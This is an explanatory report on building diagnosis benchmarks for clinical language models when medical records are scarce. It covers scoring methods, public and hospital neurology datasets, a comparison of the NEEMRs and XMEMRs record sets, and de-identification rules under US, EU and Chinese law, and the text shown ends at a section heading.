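# Building benchmarks for clinical language models when public medical records are scarce

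## Medical records as test material, and why few are public

An electronic medical record (EMR) is the digital file of a patient's care, with free-text notes, test results and diagnoses. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read these files and propose a diagnosis, summarise a hospital stay or find patients with a given disease. Developers measure how well models do these tasks by testing them on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with reference answers and a scoring rule.

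Hospitals keep most of their medical records private, so researchers have few to test models on. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients. The rest used simulated scenarios (1,857 studies) or exam-style tasks (1,704). The share is almost the same in eye medicine, where *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* counts 45 studies with real patient data out of 187.

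Neurology studies often use patient data, but studying one hospital's files does not by itself produce a test set that anyone else can use. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a review of 36 studies, includes 17 that analysed existing clinical data and 6 that followed patients forward in time. The reviewers rated all 36 at high risk of bias.

### What a neurology record contains

Watkins (2025) points out in *Building Models of Neurological Language* that neurologists write down almost everything as free text, in clinic letters, inpatient notes and reports of investigations. Unlike a blood count, an account of how a tremor began and spread does not fit in a table.

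A hospital record usually opens with the chief complaint, a few words on why the patient came. The history of present illness describes how the symptoms developed, and the past medical and family histories list the patient's earlier diseases and those of relatives. The physical examination comes next, and in neurology it covers strength, sensation, reflexes, coordination, speech and eye movements. Test results follow, from brain scans, blood and spinal fluid tests, and perhaps an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The discharge diagnosis is the clinicians' conclusion when the patient leaves.

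Many clinicians arrange these parts in four blocks known as SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinicians observe and measure), assessment (what they conclude) and plan (what they intend to do). A record can be used as a test because the subjective and objective blocks contain the evidence and the assessment contains the answer.

### From record to test item

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *DiReCT*, built their benchmark along this line, using 511 notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records, which omit details that could reveal who the patient is. The model receives six parts of the subjective and objective blocks: chief complaint, present illness, past history, family history, examination and test results. The primary discharge diagnosis serves as the reference diagnosis, the one the benchmark counts as correct. The team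 removed by hand any wording in the input that disclosed it. If a note mentions "her known multiple sclerosis", a model could repeat the diagnosis without working it out from the findings, a fault called answer leakage.

A model's accuracy is the share of notes for which its diagnosis matches the reference. Physicians also marked the findings in each note that support the diagnosis, about 12 per note in neurology, so that the benchmark could score evidence separately. OpenAI's GPT-4 turbo named the right diagnosis for 75% of the neurology notes, but the overlap between the findings it cited and those the physicians marked was only 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

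It is hard to decide whether two diagnoses match, because the same condition can have different names. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 turbo a list of the possible diagnoses, its accuracy across all specialties was 0.636. Without a list or other guidance, it was 0.074. They attributed the drop to inconsistent wording of diagnosis names. For example, a model that writes "cerebral infarction" where the reference has "ischaemic stroke" has made no medical error. But a list also narrows the choice, so some of the drop probably reflects real diagnostic errors.

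The usual way to keep differences in wording from affecting the score is to translate both the model's answer and the reference into diagnosis codes. The tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), a catalogue from the World Health Organization, gives each disease a code of letters and digits. Multiple sclerosis is G35, epilepsy G40, migraine G43 and a stroke from a blocked artery I63. American hospitals use a more detailed version, ICD-10-CM. The scorer still has to choose a level of detail. Migraine without aura is G43.0 and migraine with aura is G43.1, so an answer that confuses them is marked correct if the scorer compares only the first three characters, but wrong if it also compares the fourth.

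A developer also cannot use the codes in a patient's file as they are. *Harvard Electroencephalography Database* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 191 ICD-10 codes per patient, in 44 distinct categories. These codes have accumulated over years of visits, and most are irrelevant to any one admission.

### Precision, recall and F1

Wang and colleagues kept only notes with a single discharge diagnosis. Many patients leave hospital with several, and a plain right-or-wrong score doesn't work for their notes. In an invented record, a 71-year-old woman arrives with sudden weakness of the right arm and trouble finding words. A scan shows a fresh stroke, her heartbeat is irregular and her blood pressure is high. The three reference diagnoses are ischaemic stroke, atrial fibrillation and hypertension. A model gives four diagnoses, of which ischaemic stroke and hypertension are correct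 and epilepsy and migraine are wrong.

- Precision is the share of given diagnoses that are correct: 2/4 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of correct diagnoses that the model gave: 2/3 ≈ 0.67.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model gains little by listing every possible diagnosis. If a model lists 30 diagnoses, including all three correct ones, its recall is 1.0 and its precision is 0.10. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1, the harmonic mean, is 0.18.

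F1 also gives every diagnosis equal weight. The model above missed the atrial fibrillation, a likely cause of the stroke and a reason to prescribe blood thinners, but it would have scored the same if it had missed the hypertension instead. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of invented patients, therefore reports an F1 weighted by severity.

Some tasks have no list of diagnoses to compare. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simulated consultations where a physician asks for help over four turns. A second language model checks each reply against a list of criteria, such as whether a laboratory value is correct, and the reply's score is the share of criteria it meets.

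### Four kinds of scarcity

When developers say that records are scarce, they may mean any of four things, and curing one of them does not cure the others.

Few medical record datasets are public, so many benchmarks use the same one. Wang and colleagues drew on MIMIC-IV in 2024, and Du and colleagues did so two years later for their 324 consultations. Results from two such benchmarks are not fully independent evidence, because the benchmarks share one hospital's patients, note templates and documentation habits.

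Public medical records come from few hospitals and are in few languages. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), the free-text part of the MIMIC-IV database, contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports, all from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The official documentation lists no other kinds of note, so the clinic letters that much of neurology relies on are missing. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of medical datasets, most of them in English and a handful in Chinese. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), who reviewed public clinical text worldwide, write that limited access makes it harder for poorer regions and institutions to take part in the research.

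Any one specialty has few cases. Of the 511 notes in DiReCT, 77 are neurological: 28 on stroke, 27 on multiple sclerosis, 10 on Alzheimer's disease, 8 on epilepsy and 4 on migraine. Migraine is common, but most people who have it are never hospitalized, so it rarely appears in a collection of hospital stays. With only four notes, one answer changes the migraine score by 25 percentage points. A few answers can also change which model scores higher across all the neurology notes. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, scored 0.779 and GPT-4 turbo scored 0.753, a difference of two notes (60 against 58).

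Scarcity can also lead researchers to alter the records they use. Wang and colleagues found few notes for some diagnoses, such as bacterial pneumonia, and many lacked the decisive test result. They had physicians add one missing finding to each of 73 notes. In one of their set-ups, GPT-4 turbo diagnosed 24 of these notes correctly before the addition and 40 after it.

Most "public" record sets also restrict access. Users of MIMIC-IV-Note need approved credentials, a training course and a signed agreement. The Harvard EEG database adds a separate agreement for commercial use, and its users work on a cloud platform instead of downloading files. The Brain Data Science Platform's *Brain Data Science Database 2*, a related collection, is open to non-commercial research only. Such terms affect even the choice of model. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-4 turbo in a private installation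 so that no patient text reached OpenAI or Microsoft.

### Record sets in late 2026

MIMIC-IV-Note is still the usual starting point for general hospital notes. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes it, has since added other datasets, including ER-REASON, a benchmark of clinical reasoning in the emergency room. ER-REASON's contributors review each request for access.

Neurology has more material than it had a few years ago. The Harvard database covers 108,341 patients from four Boston hospitals and links their EEG recordings to clinical notes, medications and codes. Its most common neurological diagnoses are seizures, headache and sleep disorders, so it could supply the epilepsy and migraine cases that DiReCT lacks. However, everyone in it has had an EEG, so it overrepresents people whose doctors suspected a seizure or another disturbance of brain activity. One of the four hospitals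 is also the source of MIMIC.

*The Brain Imaging and Neurophysiology Database* adds brain scans, many of them from the same patients, with findings that language models extracted from 84,960 reports. *GS-BrainText* (2026) is a set of Scottish brain scan reports. The *NeuroDiscovery AI database* covers American outpatient clinics, where most headache and much epilepsy care takes place, but its description lists coded fields, images and laboratory results rather than clinicians' notes.

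| Record set | Size | Origin | Diagnostic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-Note | 331,794 discharge summaries, 2,321,355 radiology reports | One Boston hospital | Diagnoses in the text and in linked hospital data |
| DiReCT | 511 notes, 77 in neurology | MIMIC-IV | One discharge diagnosis per note, with evidence marked by physicians |
| Harvard EEG database | 108,341 patients | Four Boston hospitals | ICD-10 codes, and EEG findings extracted mainly by software |
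| *GS-BrainText* | 8,511 radiology reports | Five Scottish health boards | 24 brain disease categories, marked by clinicians on 2,431 reports |
| *NeuroDiscovery AI database* | 355,791 patients | US neurology clinics | ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes |

The sets in this table with hundreds of thousands of patients or notes have labels that came from routine care or software, while the sets that clinicians annotated are small. Sun and colleagues say that their EEG annotations, each made by a single expert, are no substitute for verified answers. A developer who gains access to a large collection therefore still has to select the records, hide the answers and settle the reference diagnoses before using it as a benchmark. The alternative is to start from a hospital's own files, as with CMEMR and XMEMRs, the two neurology sets compared in the next section.

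### Why hospitals release so few records

Researchers most readily give privacy law as the reason for not releasing medical records. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), a study of stroke records, keeps its data closed and cites protected health information, the institution's ethics board and HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA allows release once a hospital has removed identities to a legal standard. But names, places and dates can appear anywhere in a free-text note, and Johnson and colleagues say the cost and complexity of removing them are often the major barrier to new collections of clinical text. Patients seem less of an obstacle, as research cited by Johnson and colleagues found broad willingness to share data, including free-text notes, where it serves the common good.

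Hospitals also have reason to worry about liability. A hospital that releases notes takes the blame if somebody identifies a patient, while most of the benefit goes to outside developers. It is hard to measure how much this affects hospitals' decisions, but the conditions attached to the data reflect the concern. Users of the Harvard database must promise not to attempt re-identification and must report any identifying detail they come across. The DiReCT team declares that it "will bear all responsibility in case of violation of rights".

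Even after a project has legal permission to use medical records, it still has to pay for clinicians' time to label them. For *Automated epilepsy and seizure type phenotyping with pre-trained language models*, three board-certified neurologists labelled 309 clinic notes. Two of them read each note, for a total of 618 expert readings. The set is still smaller than DiReCT, which took nine physicians and three senior reviewers. Watkins describes a Catch-22 in which software could take over this work only after learning from structured records that people have to produce by hand. Getting records out of hospital archives adds further expense. The archives are designed for storage, and *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (2023) notes that researchers often cannot access them.

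All this effort has brought little reward. According to *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, an account of a conference at MIT, researchers in the 1980s normally kept their databases closed for their own benefit, and the habit persisted three decades later. Roger Mark's group in Boston instead shared a collection of heart recordings with more than 100,000 annotations. The collection became part of a federal requirement for testing commercial algorithms, and the group later created MIMIC.

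Incentives to share records have since improved somewhat. The US National Institutes of Health strengthened its data-sharing rules in 2023, and the Brain Data Science Platform hosts datasets for free and makes them citable like papers. But de-identified notes can now be sold, which discourages sharing them for free. HealthVerity, an American data company, offers a commercial product that draws on more than 2.5 billion such notes.

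### What developers use instead

Published case reports are the closest substitute in form. Watkins collected them from journals such as *BMJ Case Reports* because they run from the patient's story through the investigations to a diagnosis. Unlike a hospital record, a case report describes a patient chosen for being unusual, and its author already knew the diagnosis when writing it.

Teaching websites supply shorter cases. DiReCT reports that cases from Medbullets, a study site for medical students, average 163 words, while its own notes average 1,075 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly every detail in a teaching case is relevant to the lesson, whereas the useful findings in a working record are mixed in with routine ones.

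Exam questions are the easiest test material to score and find, though they are harder to find for a single specialty. For neurology, Watkins gathered 81 from the British specialist examination. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among their options, which clinicians can't count on with real patients. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* that models now routinely beat people on medical licensing exams, but that how far this carries over into practice remains poorly understood. Watkins also had GPT-4 write questions from passages of neurology textbooks, which describe typical patients rather than actual ones.

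Synthetic notes avoid the privacy problem. *Synthetic Hospital* contains 1,268 invented patients with 5,602 encounters, derived from public teaching material, and anyone may use it. The truth about every patient is known, whereas a real chart contains only what clinicians noticed and wrote down. The test is also difficult. The best of ten models reached an F1 of 0.73 in reconstructing patients' problem lists, level with the average of seven physicians on a matched subset and well below the best physician's 0.89.

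Physicians who tried to tell the synthetic records from real charts were right 53% of the time, close to chance. This is good evidence that the notes read like real ones, but weaker evidence that the patients resemble those on a real neurology ward. The collection grew out of teaching material, so its mix of diseases reflects what teachers choose to teach and may differ from the mix on a ward.

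## Two neurology record sets compared

*RE-MCDF* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a diagnostic system of the same name on two sets of Chinese neurology records. NEEMRs has 1,001 records from CMEMR, which other researchers collected from a medical website. XMEMRs has 1,024 records from 2024 to 2025 from the neurology department of a Chinese hospital. The team built XMEMRs because it found too few good neurology records in earlier research. It ran the same methods on both sets, so the website collection can be compared with the hospital's own files.

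### CMEMR and its missing neurology department

Jia, Duan and colleagues (2024) introduced CMEMR (Chinese Multi-department Electronic Medical Records) in *medIKAL*. Most research on diagnosis from records used English data such as MIMIC-III, an older MIMIC release that consists mainly of intensive care stays. Jia and colleagues wanted an open Chinese collection, so they gathered records from the website iiyi and dropped those with evident problems or missing key information. Specialists from each department then checked a random batch, mainly to see whether the diagnoses were correct. Jia and colleagues don't report the size of the batch or how many errors the specialists found.

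CMEMR has 10,450 records from 14 departments. The largest are internal medicine, with 3,590 records, and neurosurgery, with 3,152. No department is labelled neurology, and Shen and colleagues do not explain how they picked the 1,001 records in NEEMRs. They call it "the neurology subset" in one place and the "cerebrovascular disease subset" in another. Those would be different sets, because neurology covers epilepsy, migraine and multiple sclerosis as well as cerebrovascular disease, which means strokes and other disorders of the brain's blood vessels.

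The NEEMRs records most likely come from internal medicine, since Chinese hospitals usually run neurology as a branch of it. They could also come from neurosurgery, but "neurosurgery" in CMEMR may be a loose translation that covers all surgery. CMEMR has no general surgery department, yet *AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) drew 506 cases from the same website, and surgery was the largest group, with 180. If NEEMRs does include neurosurgical patients, it probably has more tumours and head injuries than a neurology ward would see.

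### Is a website record a real clinical record?

Jia and colleagues print one CMEMR record in full. A 55-year-old woman comes to an ear, nose and throat department with a sore throat, laboured breathing and difficulty swallowing. The record also covers her diabetes, her uterine fibroids, the stomach pain she gets when breakfast is late, and many blood values, scans and ultrasound findings. A teaching case would leave out most of these details because they are unrelated to her throat, so their inclusion is a sign that the record began as a working file.

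The diagnoses also look as if busy doctors wrote them. The woman's record lists four: acute epiglottitis (a dangerous swelling of the flap above the windpipe), swelling of the throat, an abscess beside the right tonsil, and type 2 diabetes. The list omits her thyroid nodules, although the ultrasound found them and she takes thyroid medication. A model that added thyroid nodules would score lower on precision, even though she has them.

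In another CMEMR record, the doctor wrote the diagnoses only as "FCPD, DKA". FCPD normally stands for fibrocalculous pancreatic diabetes, a form of diabetes that arises from chronic pancreatitis. The model's output listed diabetes and chronic pancreatitis, and Jia and colleagues counted the pancreatitis as an error.

Jia and colleagues do not say who posted the records online, which hospitals they came from or how much was cut from them. Someone must have chosen which cases to post, so the collection may favour instructive ones, much as published case reports do.

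Hou, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a better idea of the raw material in *MSDiagnosis*, because they built a benchmark from the same website and counted what they removed. They collected 11,900 records, which were already anonymised and were mixed with advertisements, copyright notices and other page elements. Dropping records with missing or repeated fields left 5,096, and removing duplicate records and patients left 3,501. The team also found that 1,989 cases lacked a diagnostic result. Three students with medical training and one medical expert then reviewed the questions and answers. The finished benchmark has 2,225 records, 19% of the original number.

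Fan and colleagues tested the quality of their own selection more directly. They had doctors from ten departments review five records each and judge whether the diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and the treatment were "fundamentally correct" or "obviously incorrect". The doctors passed 47 of the 50 records (94%). With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. The share for the whole website is probably lower, because the team had already removed deficient records. The doctors also had only the text from a web page, so they could judge whether a diagnosis fitted the reported findings, but not whether those findings matched the patient's hospital chart.

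A website record therefore probably comes from a real patient, but it is an extract that outsiders can't trace back to the patient's chart. Such records are good enough for testing whether a model reaches the same conclusion as a doctor from a short written summary, but they are a weak basis for predicting how the model would do on a ward. Later users do not always distinguish between these uses. *ICA-RAG* (2025), another study of diagnosis with language models, mentions the website when describing CMEMR but also refers to "real-world clinical diagnosis challenges". Shen and colleagues more carefully call NEEMRs a public benchmark and present XMEMRs as the realistic clinical test.

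Website records may also be in the training data of language models trained on web pages, in which case a benchmark would test those models on cases they were trained on (contamination). Hospital files are much less likely to have this problem until someone releases them.

### How the team built XMEMRs

The hospital is a Grade-A tertiary hospital, the top rank in China's system. Three senior neurologists carried out the quality control, meaning the checks that records and reference diagnoses pass before they enter a benchmark. They worked with three exclusion criteria, or stated rules for leaving a record out:

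- Missing information. A record with no physical examination would presumably fail here.
- Inconsistent documentation. An example might be a history that describes weakness on the left side and an examination that finds it on the right.
- Insufficient diagnostic evidence. A diagnosis of stroke with no scan to support it could fall under this rule.

Shen and colleagues give no examples, so the ones here are illustrations. They also do not say how much information had to be missing for a record to fail, or whether the neurologists could correct an inconsistency by checking the chart. These choices affect the benchmark in ways discussed in a later section.

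The team then standardised the remaining records and annotated them by hand with confirmed diagnoses. The model receives each record from the chief complaint through the test results and has to supply the diagnoses.

XMEMRs differs from CMEMR mainly in its hand annotation. Annotators assigned diagnoses to every XMEMRs record for the test, whereas CMEMR takes each reference diagnosis from the website record, and specialists checked only a sample.

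### Length, diagnoses and content

| | NEEMRs | XMEMRs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Medical website, through CMEMR | One hospital's neurology department |
| Records | 1,001 | 1,024 |
| Label density | 2.75 | 5.48 |
| Average length | 582.4 | 2,779.2 |
| Test results | One field for examinations | Fuller, with series of laboratory results, imaging reports and electrocardiograms |
| Reference diagnoses | From the website record | Annotated by hand |

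Label density is the average number of reference diagnoses per record. XMEMRs has twice as many diagnoses per record as NEEMRs and nearly five times as much text, so the model must process more text for each diagnosis, about 507 units in XMEMRs and 212 in NEEMRs. Shen and colleagues do not name the unit. Jia and colleagues report a similar average of 559 "words" for CMEMR, but in Chinese text these may well be characters.

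The extra text in XMEMRs comes partly from laboratory results recorded over several days. Such a series shows how a value changed, but it also contains many normal values that the model has to ignore.

The gap in label density may arise because records on the website list fewer of each patient's diagnoses than hospital records do. Hou and colleagues found an average of 2.79 final diagnoses in their benchmark, which covers 12 departments, almost the same as the 2.75 in NEEMRs. Just under three diagnoses seems to be usual for records on this website, whatever the specialty. A stroke patient with high blood pressure, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and a narrowed neck artery could have five diagnoses in a hospital file and two on the website. The hospital's patients may also have had more diseases, and the published figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

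### The system and its scores

In RE-MCDF, a language model proposes diagnoses with their supporting findings and gives extra weight to abnormal results. It adds candidates from a medical knowledge graph that links 1.7 million diseases, symptoms, tests and other items. The same model, prompted to act as several specialists, then scores the candidates and lowers the scores of those that rule each other out or closely resemble each other. If conflicts remain, they are sent back to be checked against the record again.

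Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a 78-year-old woman who has dizziness, nausea and very high blood pressure. The system ranks bleeding in the brain first and rates a blocked artery as less likely, because it treats the two as mutually exclusive. But the input already included a CT finding of bleeding in the left cerebellum, so the main diagnosis required little reasoning. Imaging reports are legitimate evidence that doctors also use, but they make some diagnoses much easier than others. Shen and colleagues do not mention removing diagnostic wording from the reports in XMEMRs.

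For scoring, Jia and colleagues used fuzzy matching to convert the model's answers and the reference diagnoses into ICD-10 terms. This method accepts a term if its wording is similar enough, with the threshold set at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shen and colleagues adopted the same matching. Fuzzy matching can produce errors. In the example of the 78-year-old, "cerebellar dysfunction" appears with the code G31.84, which means mild cognitive impairment in the American version of ICD-10. If errors like this also occur in the scoring, they add noise to every F1 score on both sets.

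The team ran each method with two base models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba and GLM-4-9B from Zhipu AI. Both are small open models from 2024, far behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the scores are more useful for comparing the two sets than for judging what AI can do now. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for a selection of the methods.

| Method | Approach | Qwen2.5, NEEMRs | Qwen2.5, XMEMRs | GLM-4, NEEMRs | GLM-4, XMEMRs |
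|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Model simply names the diseases | 41.28 | 35.35 | – | – |
| Chain of thought | Model reasons in steps | 38.40 | 33.90 | 40.37 | 36.55 |
| Tree of thoughts | Model explores several lines of reasoning | 40.38 | 32.30 | 38.26 | 37.15 |
| MindMap | Prompt includes facts from a graph | 43.65 | 37.43 | 41.82 | 36.88 |
| medIKAL | Model and graph both propose candidates | 41.47 | 38.28 | 40.07 | 38.34 |
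| Graph-CoT | Model searches a graph step by step | 43.46 | 38.76 | 40.36 | 38.16 |
| MAGIC | Several model roles and a graph | 34.42 | 34.05 | 36.67 | 36.67 |
| KERAP | Several model roles and a graph | 36.81 | 35.01 | 37.47 | 37.28 |
| RE-MCDF | Several model roles and a graph | 44.11 | 40.48 | 42.25 | 40.38 |

No method scored higher on XMEMRs than on NEEMRs. Shen and colleagues infer from this that the hospital records are harder, a claim which this report examines later. The size of the drop depended heavily on the base model. Across the eleven methods in the main comparison, F1 fell by an average of 4.1 points with Qwen2.5 but only 1.6 points with GLM-4. A developer who had tried only GLM-4 might have concluded that the two sets were about equally hard.

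The choice of record set also changes the ranking. With Qwen2.5, tree of thoughts ranked fifth of the eleven methods on NEEMRs and last on XMEMRs. RE-MCDF ranked first in all four columns, but its lead over the next method on NEEMRs was less than half a point with either model. On XMEMRs, its lead was 1.7 points with Qwen2.5 and 2.0 with GLM-4. The section on what a score can show discusses whether gaps of this size are reliable.

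With Qwen2.5, direct prompting did surprisingly well, beating seven of the ten rival methods on both sets, including chain of thought and the two other systems that use several model roles. Much of the added complexity in this field therefore made the diagnoses worse, at least with this model. RE-MCDF improved on direct prompting by 2.8 points on NEEMRs and 5.1 on XMEMRs.

Part of that difference probably comes from label density. Removing the part of RE-MCDF that compares diseases with one another lowered F1 by 0.4 points on NEEMRs and 1.9 on XMEMRs. Three candidate diagnoses form only 3 pairs, while six form 15, so a longer list leaves more room for contradictions. Letting the knowledge graph add two candidates instead of one lowered F1 by 1.3 points on NEEMRs and 0.3 on XMEMRs. Shen and colleagues argue that an extra suggestion is more likely to be irrelevant when a record has few correct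 diagnoses. A benchmark's label density can therefore favour one system design over another.

Senior neurologists also reviewed a sample of the system's reasoning on XMEMRs. They approved 39 of 46 judgements about how diseases relate, such as which ones exclude each other, 362 of 371 judgements about which diseases are easily confused, and 144 of 194 changes to the scores. This supports the claim that the system reasons sensibly, but it isn't evidence for the quality of the benchmark, because the reviewers did not check the reference diagnoses.

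### What Shen and colleagues do not report

The paper does not report how many records the neurologists excluded, so the 1,024 records could be nearly all of the department's eligible admissions or a small and unusually tidy fraction. Hou and colleagues give a count for almost every step, which shows that four out of five records were dropped.

There is also no figure for inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent clinicians give the same judgement, usually corrected for chance. Three neurologists took part in the quality control, but they may have each judged every record independently, discussed the records together or divided them up. It is also unclear whether the same three assigned the diagnoses. Without this information, nobody can tell how many of the model's apparent errors are cases on which neurologists would disagree.

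Nor do Shen and colleagues state how many diagnoses each method had to give. The number can be worked out from the scores, assuming that the team pooled its counts over all records. Recall and precision have the same numerator, the number of correct diagnoses, so it cancels out of their ratio:

diagnoses given per record = label density × recall / precision

RE-MCDF with Qwen2.5 had 46.13% recall and 42.28% precision on NEEMRs, so it gave 2.75 × 46.13 / 42.28 ≈ 3.0 diagnoses per record. On XMEMRs, recall was 42.33% and precision 38.78%, which gives 5.48 × 42.33 / 38.78 ≈ 6.0. The team apparently asked for three diagnoses per record on NEEMRs and six on XMEMRs. On an average XMEMRs record, about 2.3 of the six were correct.

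The number of diagnoses listed per record strongly affects the scores. When Jia and colleagues varied it for medIKAL on CMEMR, listing one diagnosis gave a recall of 27% and a precision of 57%, while listing ten gave a recall of 61% and a precision of 14%. F1 was highest with two diagnoses, at 37.3, and fell to 22.7 with ten. XMEMRs averages 5.48 diagnoses per record, so if Shen and colleagues had listed only three, recall could not have passed 55%. Matching the list length to each set's average is a reasonable way to avoid this limit, but a doctor with a new patient does not know in advance how many diagnoses to look for.

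The last gap concerns privacy. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, did not mention releasing the data. The version of 23 March states that the code and datasets are public on GitHub but does not describe how the team de-identified the hospital records, so readers can't judge how hard it would be to identify a patient.

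## De-identification and what it removes

All the usual de-identification methods change the text that a model reads. A developer has to check how many identifying details remain in the records and how much medical content the method removed.

### One stroke record in four versions

De-identification means removing or replacing details in a record that could reveal who the patient is. In pseudonymisation, which is one form of it, a code replaces the patient's name and somebody keeps the key that links the two. Calling a record anonymised is a stronger claim, because it means that nobody can reasonably work out who the patient is.

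| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Margaret Hale, 93, a retired beekeeper from Alder Falls, Vermont, went to bed well at 22:00 on 3 March 2025 and woke at 06:00 on 4 March unable to move her right arm. |
| Pseudonymised | Patient 017, 93, a retired beekeeper from Alder Falls, Vermont, went to bed well at 22:00 on 3 March 2025 and woke at 06:00 on 4 March unable to move her right arm. |
| De-identified under US rules | [NAME], aged 90 or over, a retired beekeeper from [TOWN], Vermont, went to bed well at 22:00 on [DATE] 2025 and woke at 06:00 on [DATE] unable to move her right arm. |
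| Probably anonymous | An elderly woman woke unable to move her right arm. |

The hospital can identify Patient 017 from its key, and a neighbour in Alder Falls could recognise the patient without it. The third version reveals much less, but Vermont probably has few retired beekeepers in their nineties who had a stroke in 2025. The last version is hard to connect with anyone, but it no longer includes the eight-hour window in which the stroke began.

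### What the law requires

HIPAA gives American hospitals two ways to de-identify patient records. The US Department of Health and Human Services explains both in *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012).

The first route, Safe Harbor, is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that belong to the patient or to relatives, employers and household members:

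- names
- places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a postcode may stay if enough people live there
- dates, except the year, and ages above 89
- telephone and fax numbers, and email, web and internet protocol addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers
- fingerprints and other biometric data, and full-face photographs
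- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

The last item on the list has no clear limits. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) count hospital abbreviations and building names under it. For example, "TCH" in a note points to Texas Children's Hospital, although the list doesn't explicitly mention abbreviations or hospitals.

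The second route is Expert Determination. Under the rule, as quoted by Mondaq, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that "the risk is very small" that anyone could use the information to identify a patient, and must document the analysis. The law doesn't set a number for "very small" or require the expert to have a particular degree. This route takes more work, but it can leave exact dates in a record if the other details are unlikely enough to identify the patient, so a stroke benchmark that depends on timing may need it.

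HIPAA also lets a hospital attach a code for linking a de-identified record back to the patient, if it keeps the method secret. In Europe, such a record could count as pseudonymised rather than anonymised.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, but it has no checklist for deciding what is anonymous. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent coded shareholder comments to Deloitte and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU institutions, argued that the comments were personal data as long as the key existed. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the court ruled that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who lacks reasonable means of identifying anyone.

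The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, based its new guidance on this case. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, data is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. This can depend on which organisation holds the data, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The final guidelines are to replace a 2014 opinion.

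Stroke notes in a benchmark could therefore be anonymous when held by a university group that has no key and no other data on the patients. The argument is much weaker for notes on a public website, because the patients' neighbours and colleagues can read them too.

According to the law firm William Fry, data meets the draft's inference criterion if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from it. Data that fails is not automatically personal, but the organisation must analyse whether the failure allows identification in practice. Van Bael & Bellis (2026), another law firm, notes that the EDPB wants organisations to repeat the assessment periodically because AI may make re-identification easier.

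The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, and the GDPR itself could also change. The European Commission had proposed to add its own interpretation of the ruling to the regulation. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, reports that the EDPB and the EDPS opposed this and that the Council of the EU rejected the approach in February. Talks on the GDPR provisions were still under way in July, according to SKW Schwarz, a German law firm.

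China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, uses the same words in a different sense. Article 73 defines de-identification as processing after which nobody can identify the person without additional information, which is close to what Europeans call pseudonymisation. It defines anonymisation as processing that makes identification impossible and cannot be reversed. Only anonymised data falls outside the law. Medical data counts as sensitive, and Article 25 forbids organisations to publish personal information without the person's separate consent. Removing the names from a dataset like XMEMRs would therefore not be enough for open release if somebody could still identify a patient by combining a record with other information.

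### Redaction, surrogates, shifted dates and capped ages

Redaction deletes an identifier or puts a marker in its place. In MIMIC-IV-Note the marker is always three underscores, so a reader has to guess from the sentence whether it replaced a name, a town or a date.

Surrogate replacement swaps real details for invented ones, such as "Ruth Ortiz" for "Margaret Hale". Its main advantage is that it protects the identifiers that the software misses, an effect known as hiding in plain sight. Suppose that a set of notes contains 1,000 names and the software misses 20. After redaction, every name left in the text is real, whereas after surrogate replacement the 20 real names are mixed with 980 invented ones, and a name picked at random has a 2% chance of being real.

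The invented details that replace real ones have to be consistent. If Mrs Hale becomes Mrs Ortiz in the admission note and Mrs Lund in the discharge summary, a model may treat her as two people. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), an open de-identification tool, therefore uses the same replacements across a patient's notes.

Date shifting moves all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. Seizures on 10 May and 24 May might be moved to 2 August and 16 August, still 14 days apart. The shift removes the true season, which matters for diseases such as tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection that people mostly catch in the warmer months. Phrases such as "since Christmas" remain in the text and may contradict the shifted dates.

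Age capping puts everyone above 89 into a single group, "90 or over". Few people in any one place are that old, so an exact age would make them much easier to identify.

### How many identifiers the tools find

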